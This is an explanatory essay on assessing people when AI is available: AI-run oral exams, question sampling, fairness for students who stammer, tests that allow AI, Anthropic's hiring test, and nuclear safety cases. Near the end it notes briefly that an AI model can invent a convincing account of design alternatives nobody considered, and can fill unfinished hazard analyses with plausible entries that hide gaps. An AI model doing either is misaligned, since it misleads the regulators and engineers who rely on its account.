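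Challen and Zilles had the most trouble with grading. In a class of 11 students, they tried typed exams conducted by an AI on general topics rather than on submitted work. When another AI model re-marked the transcripts, its grades matched the originals only 35% of the time. The original system gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts and the second model gave it to two, mostly because the original system gave too much credit for answers its own questions had prompted. When the two researchers marked ten transcripts separately, they agreed on six.

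| Trial | Examiner | Students | Consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Staff, spoken | 628 | Two exams correlated 0.34 | About 17 minutes of staff time per student for both exams |
| Sarne and colleagues | AI, typed | 247 | Two exams correlated 0.31 | At most $1.37 per exam, on average |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos | AI, spoken | 73 | Graders first agreed on 29% and 49% of scores | $0.29 and $0.96 per exam for grading |
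| Challen and Zilles | AI, typed | 11 | Second AI matched 35% of grades | $0.27 per exam |

The consistency figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A correlation between two exams depends partly on which questions happened to come up, while agreement between graders doesn't.

### How many questions, and for how many students

Reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects stable differences between them rather than chance. If one question has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of k similar questions:

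reliability of k questions = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If r is 0.4, three questions have a reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67, and six have one of 2.4 ÷ 3, or 0.80. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the typical error in one person's score would be about 4.5 marks with six questions, 6 with three and 8 with one, so one question is a poor basis for failing anyone.

The formula assumes that the questions are equally good and their errors independent. Six questions about the same loop would be less reliable than the formula implies, and so would six questions from an examiner who dislikes the student. It is better to ask about different parts of the work and, when the stakes are high, to have a second person mark the answers.

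Sarne and colleagues' correlation of 0.31 looks worrying by this standard if it is the reliability of one examination as a measure of how well a student understands coursework in general. Combining two examinations would then give a reliability of just under 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take nine. But the correlation may understate how well an examination can show that a student understands one particular piece of work, because the two examinations covered different programs, typically about three weeks apart, and some students probably did understand one program better than the other.

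In a course with 200 students and eight assignments each, interviewing every student about every assignment for six and a half minutes would take about 173 hours. If each submission instead had a one-in-five chance of selection, the interviews would take about 35 hours, but each student would have a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of never being questioned. That is about 34 students. To get the chance below 5%, instructors would have to ask students about nearly a third of submissions.

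A better plan for the same staff time is to question every student at least once, at a time they can't predict, and some students twice. A student who understands all but two of the eight assignments could still easily avoid being asked about those two, so poor answers on one assignment should lead to questions about others.

Evaluators can also choose whom to question. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) describes an engineering course that gives everyone a supervised exam and reserves oral follow-up for students whose other evidence is incomplete or inconsistent. This saves time, but markers suspect some students more readily than others. For example, a marker may find it odd that a student with hesitant spoken English writes well. Choosing students at random avoids that problem, and a course can use both methods.

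### Fluency and disability

Examiners can mistake a confident speaker for someone who understands. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) points to marking schemes that reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". About 1% of adults stammer, and for them a long pause may mean only that they are physically struggling to produce a word. An examiner who takes that pause for ignorance is marking speech rather than understanding. Hurst adds that 25% more time does little to help someone whose speech has blocked in front of an audience.

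The harm can be large. In the Bayes example, an author who answered poorly had a 17% chance of understanding the work. If stammering means that only 60% of people who understand their work answer well, instead of 90%, that chance rises to 44% for people who stammer. An examiner who treats poor answers the same way for everyone will fail many people who understand their work.

Hurst wants universities to remove fluency from marking schemes unless a course is meant to teach public speaking. Hurst doesn't want them to excuse these students from oral work altogether, since that would deny them practice and suggest lower expectations. Hurst also suggests recorded presentations with written questions afterwards. That would help with speech, but a student who answers at home can ask an AI model, so the written part needs supervision.

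Typed questions in a supervised room seem the best general solution, but Peh and colleagues warn that questions about one's own work may favour fluent readers and writers. The link between length and scores at Bar-Ilan is consistent with that. People working in a second language can struggle in either format. One of Ipeirotis and Rizakos's international students had difficulty with putting thoughts into English under pressure, not with remembering the material. Letting students choose their language, as Bar-Ilan did with Hebrew and English, is a simple improvement where staff or software can manage it.

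Oral exams can also be stressful. In the first New York group, 83% of survey respondents found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. The software often asked several questions at once and interrupted silences with "Are you there?", and students found its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive. After some fixes, the figure fell to 63%. About two-thirds of respondents in both groups thought the exam tested their real understanding.

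### Biased or inconsistent examiners

Human examiners differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite a British clinical exam in which these differences alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) adds that even notes taken during a viva can't fully remove the subjectivity. A transcript helps more, because a second marker can read the candidate's exact words without hearing an accent or seeing a face.

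An AI examiner can treat all students the same way and still mark them wrongly. At Bar-Ilan, the AI code reviewer wrongly deducted marks from 148 of 216 submissions because of a fault in a file that staff had supplied. Staff also upheld all five appeals that contested the questioning itself. Five is a small share of 546 examinations, but students who didn't appeal may also have had a case. An AI-run exam that counts towards a degree therefore needs a person who can read the transcript and change the mark.

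### Rehearsed answers and hidden help

Students can ask a model to predict the questions and answer them, then memorise the answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think this matters little, because a student who can handle any follow-up has in effect learned the material. That seems right if the examiner changes the conditions, as with the ten-second sensor, but not if the questions are predictable. When their AI examiner was told to choose at random among eight cases, it picked the same one in six of its first seven exams, so students could have warned each other. The researchers fixed this by having ordinary code choose the case.

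A more serious weakness of remote interviews is that a candidate can hear a model's answers through an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos's students took the exam unsupervised and recorded themselves, and the researchers concede that they couldn't fully prevent such help. Good follow-up questions don't solve this, since a model can answer those too. Sarne and colleagues used locked-down computers in a room with cameras, and staff checked samples of the recordings. Questioning therefore still requires supervision, but for perhaps fifteen minutes instead of weeks of work.

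### The cost of questioning

According to *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the objection to oral assessment that teachers raised most consistently at a workshop on computing courses was that it is hard to use with large classes. This hardly applies to a seminar of 15. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* that Emily Hammer, at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs oral exams with written papers in seminars. Teachers of a course with several hundred students usually have to choose between spot checks, a large team of examiners and software.

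Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute spoken exam run by software would cost about $3.40 at full voice prices, while two human graders at $25 an hour would cost about $21 for a 25-minute exam. The saving in staff time is proportionally smaller. The Bar-Ilan system took about 80 hours to build and 40 to run, compared with 146 hours for a person to sit through the same examinations. A human examiner would also have to prepare and mark them, and most of the saving in the first term would come from avoiding that work. The saving is larger when a course uses the system again.

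### Explaining work and being able to do it

Someone who can explain a piece of work may still be unable to produce anything like it. A student could study the alarm function for an hour, answer every question about it, and then fail to write a similar one from scratch. Whether this matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A manager who has to approve a hazard analysis mainly needs to understand it and see what is wrong with it, while a programming course may also be expected to produce graduates who can program. An examiner has to set a new task to test whether students can program, and has to let them use a model to test how well they work with one.

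## The view that tests should measure people working with AI

Some employers now want to know how well a candidate would do new work with an AI model's help, which an oral defence of finished work can't show. According to The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026), candidates for non-technical jobs also have to show how they would use such tools. On this view, evaluators should let candidates use AI and measure what the candidates contribute, because a test without AI measures a skill that the job no longer requires.

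People don't always contribute something useful when they work with AI. Peh and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An engineer who overrules a correct model, or trusts a wrong one, makes the joint work worse.

Employers disagree on how far to change their tests. Most engineers at the trading firm Jane Street use language models every day, but in November 2026 the firm announced only a modest change to its interviews, in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*.

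### Books, calculators and scripted partners

In the past, examiners have changed what they test to suit new tools. When they let students bring books to exams, they had to stop asking for facts that students could look up and start asking them to apply those facts.

Allowing calculators required test makers to sort questions more carefully. The SAT, the American university admissions test, began allowing them in 1994. In *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, Dorans and Lawrence (1994) found that some SAT questions measured quite different skills when students had a calculator, which made those questions unsuitable for the new test. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the country, sorts its maths questions by whether a calculator is of no use, optional or needed.

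An experiment with 200 American college students shows why the sorting has to be done question by question. Boyle and Farreras (2015), in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, gave half of them a basic calculator for ten arithmetic questions from a 1932 primary school test. Asked to multiply 92 by 34, 23% of those without a calculator got it wrong, and nobody with one did. Another question said that Jane had $2.75 and Mary had $0.95 more than Jane, and asked how much they had together. On this one, 21% of students without a calculator were wrong, and 17% of those with one. The calculator could add, but students still had to see that they needed to work out Mary's amount first. This question therefore tested much the same thing with or without a calculator, whereas the multiplication no longer tested anything once calculators were allowed.

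A tool can be acceptable in one exam and not in another. Some calculators can solve equations symbolically, and College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* bans them from the SAT but not from AP exams, which cover university-level material. It explains that they interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT is designed to test. Presumably, SAT questions often test whether students can solve an equation, while AP questions require it only as a step toward the answer.

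Other tests include a second party, whose behavior examiners have usually scripted. Medical schools train actors to present the same symptoms to every student. In 2015 the international PISA tests measured collaborative problem solving by pairing each pupil with computer characters that behaved the same way for everyone.

Peh and colleagues argue that neither approach works well with a language model. Redesigning questions is much harder when the model can often do the whole task, and scripting the model would remove the mistakes that people who work with AI have to catch.

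### Effects with a tool and effects of it

In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished two ways a technology can affect someone's thinking. Effects *with* a technology are changes in what the person can do while using it, and effects *of* a technology are changes that remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* compares the first to a pianist who plays more rhythmically while a metronome is ticking, and the second to one whose own playing has improved.

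The two effects can go in opposite directions. In the Turkish trial, students with an ordinary chatbot did better than those without AI during practice (an effect with AI) but worse in the unaided exam that followed (an effect of AI).

Salomon and colleagues also asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. In *Beyond integrity and security*, the educator Cohen Ambrose accepts that much student work is now a joint product of student and AI, and concludes that universities should ask whether the student's ability holds up in unfamiliar situations, with or without AI, instead of whether the student "really" made the work. A nursing student who calculates doses correctly in a quiet exam hall hasn't shown that they can do it during a cardiac arrest on a night shift. This is Kane's extrapolation problem, and it affects supervised exams as much as coursework.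 Ambrose says a good assessment would detect "coherence", but gives no procedure for measuring it.

Peh and colleagues apply the distinction to hiring. They argue that an employer receives what the person and the AI produce together, so the test should observe the candidate working with the AI. The employer also needs someone who can correct and defend the work, so the test should check the candidate's understanding separately, with the AI switched off.

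### English tests for students who use AI

University applicants who didn't grow up speaking English usually take a test such as TOEFL or IELTS without any help. Universities infer that those who do well can cope with reading, writing and discussion in their courses, but these activities have changed while the test has stayed the same.

Gui (2026) argues in *When the Target Domain Changes* that this inference has weakened because students now use AI to summarise articles, translate and revise drafts. Gui calls the problem AI-mediated construct drift. AI changes the abilities students need, but the test is still designed, and its scores interpreted, as if students work alone. The usual statistical checks may not reveal this. Two markers can agree perfectly on an essay, and the scores can keep correlating with those on other English tests if all the tests rest on the same outdated assumption.

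Gui would keep unaided tests, because a student needs English to notice that a translation is implausible or that an AI's revision has changed the meaning of a sentence. But Gui thinks that a TOEFL or IELTS score should count as evidence of "unaided academic English proficiency", and that a university needs more evidence before treating it as proof of readiness for courses where students use AI.

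To gather that evidence, Gui proposes giving every candidate the same AI assistant, with fixed limits on what it may do, and recording how they use it. In a sample task, candidates read two academic texts and write a short argument that draws on both. The assistant can explain vocabulary, summarise single paragraphs and point out where a draft is hard to follow, but it can't write a thesis statement or a full paragraph of argument. One text comes with an AI summary containing two factual errors, which candidates have to find and correct. Markers could score the essay, the error-finding and the use of the assistant separately.

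The argument is conceptual, and Gui presents construct drift as a hypothesis. The premise seems sound, since nearly all the undergraduates in HEPI's survey had used AI to help with assessed work. But if universities follow the Office for Students and use more AI-free assessment, students will need to write without AI more often, and the old tests will regain some relevance.

Gui also raises a fairness problem. Checking sources and spotting what an AI has made up are useful skills for every student, but native speakers don't take these tests. If the tests began to cover those skills, only international applicants would have to prove they had them.

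### When to restrict, scaffold or require AI

Gao and colleagues offer science teachers a procedure for choosing among three policies on AI use. Teachers first decide whether the ability they want to assess includes working with AI. If it does, and the task can separate the student's contribution from the model's, Gao and colleagues recommend requiring students to use AI.

If the construct doesn't include AI, the teacher asks how much AI would distort the evidence. If the distortion would be severe, the teacher considers whether the student's exchanges with AI could supply new evidence, or limits on the AI could protect the part of the task that matters. If either would work, the teacher can scaffold, which means allowing AI in a supporting role. The teacher restricts AI only as a last resort, when no such design works.

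A chemical company should restrict AI when testing whether an operator can react to a rising temperature without consulting anything, because the test is meant to measure unaided performance.

In Gao and colleagues' example of scaffolding with limits, students solving a physics problem may use AI to look up formulas and explain concepts, but not to produce or check the numerical answer. Software has to enforce such a limit, because students who can open a second chatbot in another window can ignore it. Gao and colleagues also describe scaffolding in which the student makes a scientific claim, the AI presents evidence against it, and the student revises the claim. The teacher can then see several steps of reasoning instead of one answer.

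As examples of assessments that require AI, they describe two tasks from an introductory physics course. One is about the remora, a fish that clings to sharks with a suction disc on its head. Students had to get an AI model to draw the best possible free-body diagram, which shows every force on the fish as an arrow. They then summarised their conversation with the model and listed its errors and assumptions. A student who only asked for a diagram scored 0 out of 4 for directing the AI. One who specified the swimming direction and questioned which way the suction acted scored 3. A separate scale, from 0 to 3, measured how well students judged the result.

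In the other task, students examined an AI-generated picture of a child swinging a water balloon in a horizontal circle. They listed the physics errors the AI had found, those it had missed, and any it had wrongly reported. They also had the AI draw the forces on the balloon. A common error was a separate arrow for centripetal force, even though that force is the horizontal part of the string's pull.

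These tasks depend on what Gao and colleagues call an accuracy ceiling, which means the AI must consistently miss at least one error that an expert would catch. Otherwise a student can get full marks by accepting whatever it produces. They warn that better models could remove this ceiling. The remora task's instructions give ChatGPT 5 in September 2025 as an example of a tool students might name, so the ceiling may already be gone. A student could also ask a second model to criticise the first one's diagram. The marker couldn't easily tell if a student had done this in the remora task, because students only summarised their conversations.

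Marking such work takes expertise too. One sample answer to the balloon task earned the top mark for judgement even though it wrongly said the string must be horizontal. The string has to slope downwards, because otherwise nothing would hold up the balloon's weight. The answer may have earned its mark by correctly pointing out that a real balloon would change shape. Gao and colleagues give sample answers for each score but no figures on how consistently different markers applied the scales.

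### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues work out what is lost when AI can pass a question by itself. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test called the SIAA Standard. In this test, candidates do realistic office tasks with an on-screen AI assistant.

Their model starts with a simplifying assumption. Candidates who have the skill that a question tests always pass it. Those who lack it fall back on a cheap strategy, such as pasting the task into the AI and sending back the reply. Let F be the chance that a candidate has the skill, and c, the AI floor, the chance that the best cheap strategy passes. A candidate can pass by having the skill, or by lacking it and copying successfully, so the chance of passing is:

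P = F + (1 − F) × c = c + (1 − c) × F

This has the same form as a standard model for multiple-choice questions, in which c is roughly the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, c is about 0.25, but an AI floor can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose one candidate has a 20% chance of having the skill and another has an 80% chance. If copying never works, they pass 20% and 80% of the time. If copying works half the time (c = 0.5), they pass 60% and 90% of the time, which halves the gap between them. The results are also noisier relative to the gap, so the test needs more questions to tell the two candidates apart.

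Psychometricians measure how much a question reveals about ability with a quantity called Fisher information. It depends on how steeply the pass rate rises with ability and on how much the results vary by chance:

information = (slope of P)² ÷ [P × (1 − P)]

A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which F is 0.5. For candidates at that level, the information that survives can be worked out in three steps:

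- The slope of P is (1 − c) times what it would be without copying, so its square is (1 − c)² times as large.
- P is (1 + c)/2 and 1 − P is (1 − c)/2, so the chance variation is (1 + c)(1 − c)/4. Without copying it would be 1/4, so it is (1 + c)(1 − c) times as large.
- Dividing the first result by the second gives the share of information kept.

share kept = (1 − c)² ÷ [(1 + c)(1 − c)] = (1 − c) ÷ (1 + c)

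At c = 0.5 this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, so the test needs three times as many questions to be equally precise. At c = 0.9 it is 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or one nineteenth, so it needs nineteen times as many.

| AI floor (c) | Information kept | Questions needed to replace 10 with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 13 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 17 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 30 |
| 0.85 | 8% | 124 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 190 |

The 85% rate in the worked example with Bayes' rule corresponds to a floor of 0.85, so a test that once needed ten questions would need 124. At 20 minutes per question, the test would take about 41 hours.

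The test loses more information about weaker candidates. For someone with a 10% chance of having the skill, a floor of 0.5 leaves one eleventh of the information. The test is therefore worst at distinguishing people with none of the skill from people with a little.

Peh and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates don't divide so neatly, because people edit the AI's answer in places, mix strategies, and sometimes fail tasks they could do. The multiples are therefore approximate, but any question that AI usually passes on its own will still reveal little about the candidate.

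### Estimating the floor before the test

Test designers can estimate c before any candidate sees a question by using software to simulate the copier. They run a low-effort strategy many times with the exact model candidates will use, and mark the results like any other answer.

Even if no run passes, the designers may just have been lucky. If the true floor were 0.10, each run would fail with probability 0.9, and all n runs would fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. So designers need 29 runs without a pass to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 0.10, and 59 to show that it is below 0.05.

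The SIAA Standard currently screens each question with only five runs. Five failures show only that the floor is below 0.45, and a question with a floor just under that could lose more than 60% of its information. Peh and colleagues acknowledge this and say proper certification still has to be done.

Designers also have to try the most effective shortcut they can think of, because candidates will look for it. A candidate might paste the task into the AI in pieces, or pass on each new message as it arrives. Reading the materials closely and correcting the AI's errors isn't a shortcut, because that is the skill the test is meant to measure. Designers must also check that a careful person can get full marks, since shortcuts would score zero on a question that nobody can answer, too.

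### Three kinds of question

Peh and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a question's floor might be low.

A structural question requires something that the copier's method leaves out. Suppose a candidate pastes a hazard analysis task into an AI, then receives a message that the supplier has changed the solvent. A candidate who submits the AI's first reply will fail, however good the model is. The question protects less well against a candidate who also gives the AI the new message. Other structural questions require an action, such as stopping an automated process.

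A habit-based question relies on a mistake that the model tends to make and that a careful person would fix. For example, the model may recommend a course of action when the decision belongs to someone else. If it makes this mistake in 80% of runs, the floor is about 0.2.

In the third kind, which Peh and colleagues call residue questions, candidates explain their submitted work with the AI switched off.

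A new model may behave differently, so designers have to estimate the floors again and retire questions that it can pass alone. Small changes to a question can matter as much as a change of model, so each version needs its own estimate. In one task, the designers added six facts that made no difference to what a person had to do. When the whole task was pasted in, the model then made the expected mistake in four runs in ten, down from nine in ten. When the task was pasted in pieces, the model still made the mistake in every run.

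### What 700 simulated attempts showed

In the last week of October 2026, Peh and colleagues saved about 700 runs of low-effort strategies with a current commercial model. Many traditional ways of making a task harder had no effect on the model's performance. It got a multi-step calculation right in five of five runs, and in ten of ten it detected that two figures in the materials conflicted. Given a faulty draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Left to handle customers' messages overnight, it made no wrong refunds or cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line.

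For ten of the first 16 questions, the work itself was enough to stop someone who simply copied from the AI from passing. Five stopped the copier only through follow-up questions with the AI switched off, and one had to be given without AI. Against the strongest low-effort strategies, only three of the ten still worked in every condition, and four more came to depend on the follow-up questions. So for nine of the 16, the protection against copying came from questioning people about their work rather than from watching them work with AI.

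The researchers also graded 155 plain-copier runs on 12 questions. Only one passed, on a question they have since revised. In 85 others, the copied work was correct and safe but didn't show the skill the question was testing. This is encouraging, but the designers had revised questions until this model failed them, and these runs used the plainest form of copying.

Their grading also includes a sensible approach to checking. A candidate who distrusts everything will catch every error in an AI's draft, but will also "correct" statements that were true. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells errors from true statements:

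d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of true statements changed)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches 80% of errors and changes 20% of true statements has a d′ of 1.68. Someone who catches 95% but changes 60% has a d′ of 1.39, so the second person finds more errors but is worse at telling true statements from false ones. Time doesn't affect the score, because someone who copies without reading would always finish first.

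A candidate who prefers to work alone and does the task perfectly without the AI still fails the test, because the work contains no evidence of how the candidate uses AI. The materials include every fact the task requires, so that knowledge of the job doesn't affect the result. An employer could learn from the score how carefully an engineer handles an AI's output, but would need another test to find out whether the engineer understands reactors.

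Peh and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unproven. The evidence so far supports only the scoring, and all of it comes from simulations with one model. Nobody has compared scores with supervisors' judgements of people's real work, so it isn't known whether the test predicts job performance. The team has a commercial interest in the result, and an AI assistant marked the 700 runs. Peh and colleagues also found no published validation of the commercial coding tests that already allow AI.

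### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic's experience with a hiring test that allowed AI shows how quickly AI can raise the minimum result any candidate can achieve. In January 2026, Tristan Hume described the test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Anthropic had used it since early 2024 to hire engineers who make its software run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. They could use AI, as they would on the job, and Hume expected a task of that length to be too hard for AI to finish alone.

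At first the test worked well. More than 1,000 people took it, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after being hired, found a way around a fault that was blocking a model's launch. Several of the best engineers came straight from university, and their CVs alone might not have got them hired. These examples cover only people Anthropic hired, so they don't show how the rejected candidates would have done.

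By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found where the model began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the time limit to two hours. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result after two hours. In Peh and colleagues' terms, the floor at the pass mark had risen almost to 1.

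Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because people still did important work at Anthropic with AI and ought to be able to show it in a test. Others proposed requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, by which time Claude would be well ahead, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work.

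Hume then built a new task from a difficult problem in the real job. Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. Hume finally succeeded with puzzles inspired by a series of computer games, which use a tiny and very unusual set of programming instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and Hume's colleagues could outperform it on the rest. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work.

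This made the test less realistic. Hume says that engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on hard debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying Claude's code. These tasks are difficult to test objectively in two hours. The puzzles may identify people who reason well about unfamiliar problems, but they leave out much of the current job, which is construct under-representation. They are also habit-based questions, in that they work only as long as models are bad at them.

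Hume wondered in January how long the new test would last. Cawley (2026) reports in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that an Anthropic hiring manager had given up coding interviews by the end of October because Claude is better at them.

### Unequal tools and unequal practice

Critics can object that tests like these reward people who have access to better AI. The objection is persuasive when candidates bring their own tools. If one candidate pays for the strongest model and another uses a free one, their scores may differ only because of the models they used.

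The obvious remedy is to give everyone the same tool. Peh and colleagues use the same model and the same set of instructions for every candidate, and Gui would also standardize the time limit and what the assistant may do. The SAT app has a built-in graphing calculator, so no student has to buy one.

But giving everyone the same tool can still favour some people. Boyle and Farreras describe an earlier study in which 13- and 14-year-olds did significantly better with their own calculators than with unfamiliar ones the researchers supplied. Someone who has used a similar assistant every day for two years will probably have the same advantage over someone who first uses one in the test. Practice sessions would reduce the gap. The SAT lets students bring a familiar calculator if it meets the rules, but test designers can't easily do the same with AI, because the minimum score would depend on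 which model a student brought.

Some of this advantage is real skill. An employer who wants people to be productive with AI immediately has reason to prefer the experienced user, while one who plans to train new staff for six months mainly wants to know who will learn. For the second employer, differences in prior access are a source of construct-irrelevant variance. Peh and colleagues list prior access, along with language background, among the things a fairness study should examine.

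Requiring a specific model also makes the results go out of date quickly. A certificate from 2026 would describe how someone worked with a model that their employer may have replaced by 2027. A person who was good at catching the old model's mistakes may not notice the new one's. At a minimum, the certificate should name the model and the date.

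## Safety analyses as evidence that an organisation understands its hazards

Before they can operate, many nuclear, chemical and aviation companies must give a regulator documents that explain what could go wrong and why their precautions are good enough. A regulator who accepts the documents usually concludes that the company understands its hazards, as well as that the precautions are adequate.

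A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In HAZOP, a common method in the process industries, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were problems such as no flow, too much pressure or too little cooling. For the chemical reactor in the earlier examples, the team would note that too little cooling raises the temperature, then identify causes such as a failed pump, and then safeguards such as the alarm. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from each component and ask how it could fail, while in fault tree analysis they start from an accident and work back to its causes.

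A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the reactor, the claim might be that loss of cooling won't burst the vessel. The argument would be that operators have ten minutes to add cold solvent, and that the relief valve protects the vessel if they don't. The evidence would include the hazard analysis, laboratory measurements and valve tests. Real safety cases can run to hundreds of pages.

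### What the UK nuclear regulator infers

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats safety cases as evidence of understanding. Under principle FP.4 in its *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), organisations "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their sites through comprehensive and systematic safety assessment. A plant with good safeguards therefore doesn't satisfy FP.4 if the company running it doesn't know why they work. Inspectors are assessing the company's understanding, which they infer partly from the safety case.

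FP.4 allows a company to have others do some of its analysis. Nuclear operators have long paid contractors to prepare safety cases, so ONR asks whether the operator is an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) explains that such an operator can recognise when it needs outside work, specify it, supervise it, and judge the result. If contractors write the safety case, the operator must make sure they use a suitable method and the right data. It must also understand the limits of their analysis and be able to challenge it.

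The operator's staff do not need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves, but they should be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. ONR cares about this because, it says, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

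An operator is an intelligent customer for a contractor's safety analysis if it can specify, check and defend the analysis rather than only forward it. The same test works reasonably well for an analysis produced by AI. But an operator can also check a contractor's qualifications and experience, and an inspector can ask the contractor's engineers why they rejected another design. An AI model can give a convincing answer to that question even if no one considered another design.

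ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the requirement for "effective understanding". It adds that the owner of a safety case should oversee any AI-generated parts well enough to be sure they suit their purpose, and should tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. Disclosure would help inspectors decide where to ask questions, but it wouldn't show whether anyone at the company could answer them.

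### The Nimrod safety case

A company can produce a safety case without understanding its hazards, even when people write every word. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, called it a "lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team had failed to act as an intelligent customer.

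Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, so they didn't look hard for reasons the aircraft might be unsafe. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He also recommended that safety cases be shorter and that organisations write them in-house as far as possible.

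Anyone who read the Nimrod documents closely could have seen that most of the hazard analyses were unfinished. An AI model could easily have given every hazard a classification, a plausible explanation and a list of safeguards. The team might have understood the aircraft no better, but the gaps would have been much harder to see.

### Struggle that builds understanding

Haddon-Cave's preference for in-house work assumes that people learn by writing a safety case. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist at City St George's, University of London, asks how much of that work teaches them anything. Assurance cases are arguments like safety cases, but they can also cover other properties, such as security.

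Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce a good case because they struggled from people who produce one despite struggling. Working out for two days why the temperature rises faster in a half-full vessel is the first kind of struggle, while spending those days renumbering cross-references is the second. People can also struggle and still produce a bad case.

People who see the safety case merely as a document will want to automate as much of this effort as possible, while those who use it to understand the plant will automate the renumbering and leave the work on the vessel to engineers. Bloomfield connects this to FP.4 and wants anyone evaluating an AI tool to measure its effects on understanding and efficiency separately.

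It's hard to know in advance which effort is useless. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, an engineer filling in a dull table of power supplies might notice that the alarm and the emergency pump share one. Bloomfield also had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims into a formal logical notation, and it altered or lost the meaning of 36 of them, about 13%. Bloomfield suggests that a claim that is hard to translate may need attention, so engineers could learn something even from this seemingly clerical step.

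AI can also help people understand. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for "defeaters", reasons why a safety argument might be wrong, and found that the dialogue supported understanding. The models missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found its general class. Bloomfield also warned that the exercise was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thinking. These were preliminary trials by one expert, who could tell what the models had missed. A novice might have received a long list of defeaters and trusted it too much.

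### The dispute over nuclear licensing

In nuclear licensing, the two views of a safety case lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, criticise proposals to have language models write licensing documents. They argue that the documents are only a means of ensuring that those responsible for the risks understand and control them, so a company that generates the documents without doing the reasoning defeats their purpose.

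Guerra and Khlaaf describe a Microsoft presentation about AI for nuclear licensing, in which a user gives a model a diagram of an intake well from a plant's renewal application and asks the model to describe it. They point out that nobody who needed help with this would be allowed to work on a nuclear licence. A sales demonstration may not show how real engineers would use the tool, but it suggests that the makers were thinking mainly about documents.

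Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that models make too many mistakes, and that people reviewing fluent text tend to miss them. Checking the text properly might take longer than writing it. Much of their evidence on accuracy concerns models from 2024 and early 2025, so this argument has weakened. The argument about the purpose of licensing doesn't depend on how good the models are. If anything, better models make it more important, because the documents will contain fewer mistakes that might reveal a company's ignorance.

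There is also a serious case for using AI in safety analysis. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes the preparation and review of safety documents as a critical constraint on new reactors in the United States. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory carried out the study for the National Reactor Innovation Center, a government programme that wants to link safety documents to a single store of design data. An AI could then find every mention of a component and check that the documents agree. This could make plants safer as well as save time, because an out-of-date safety case is dangerous.

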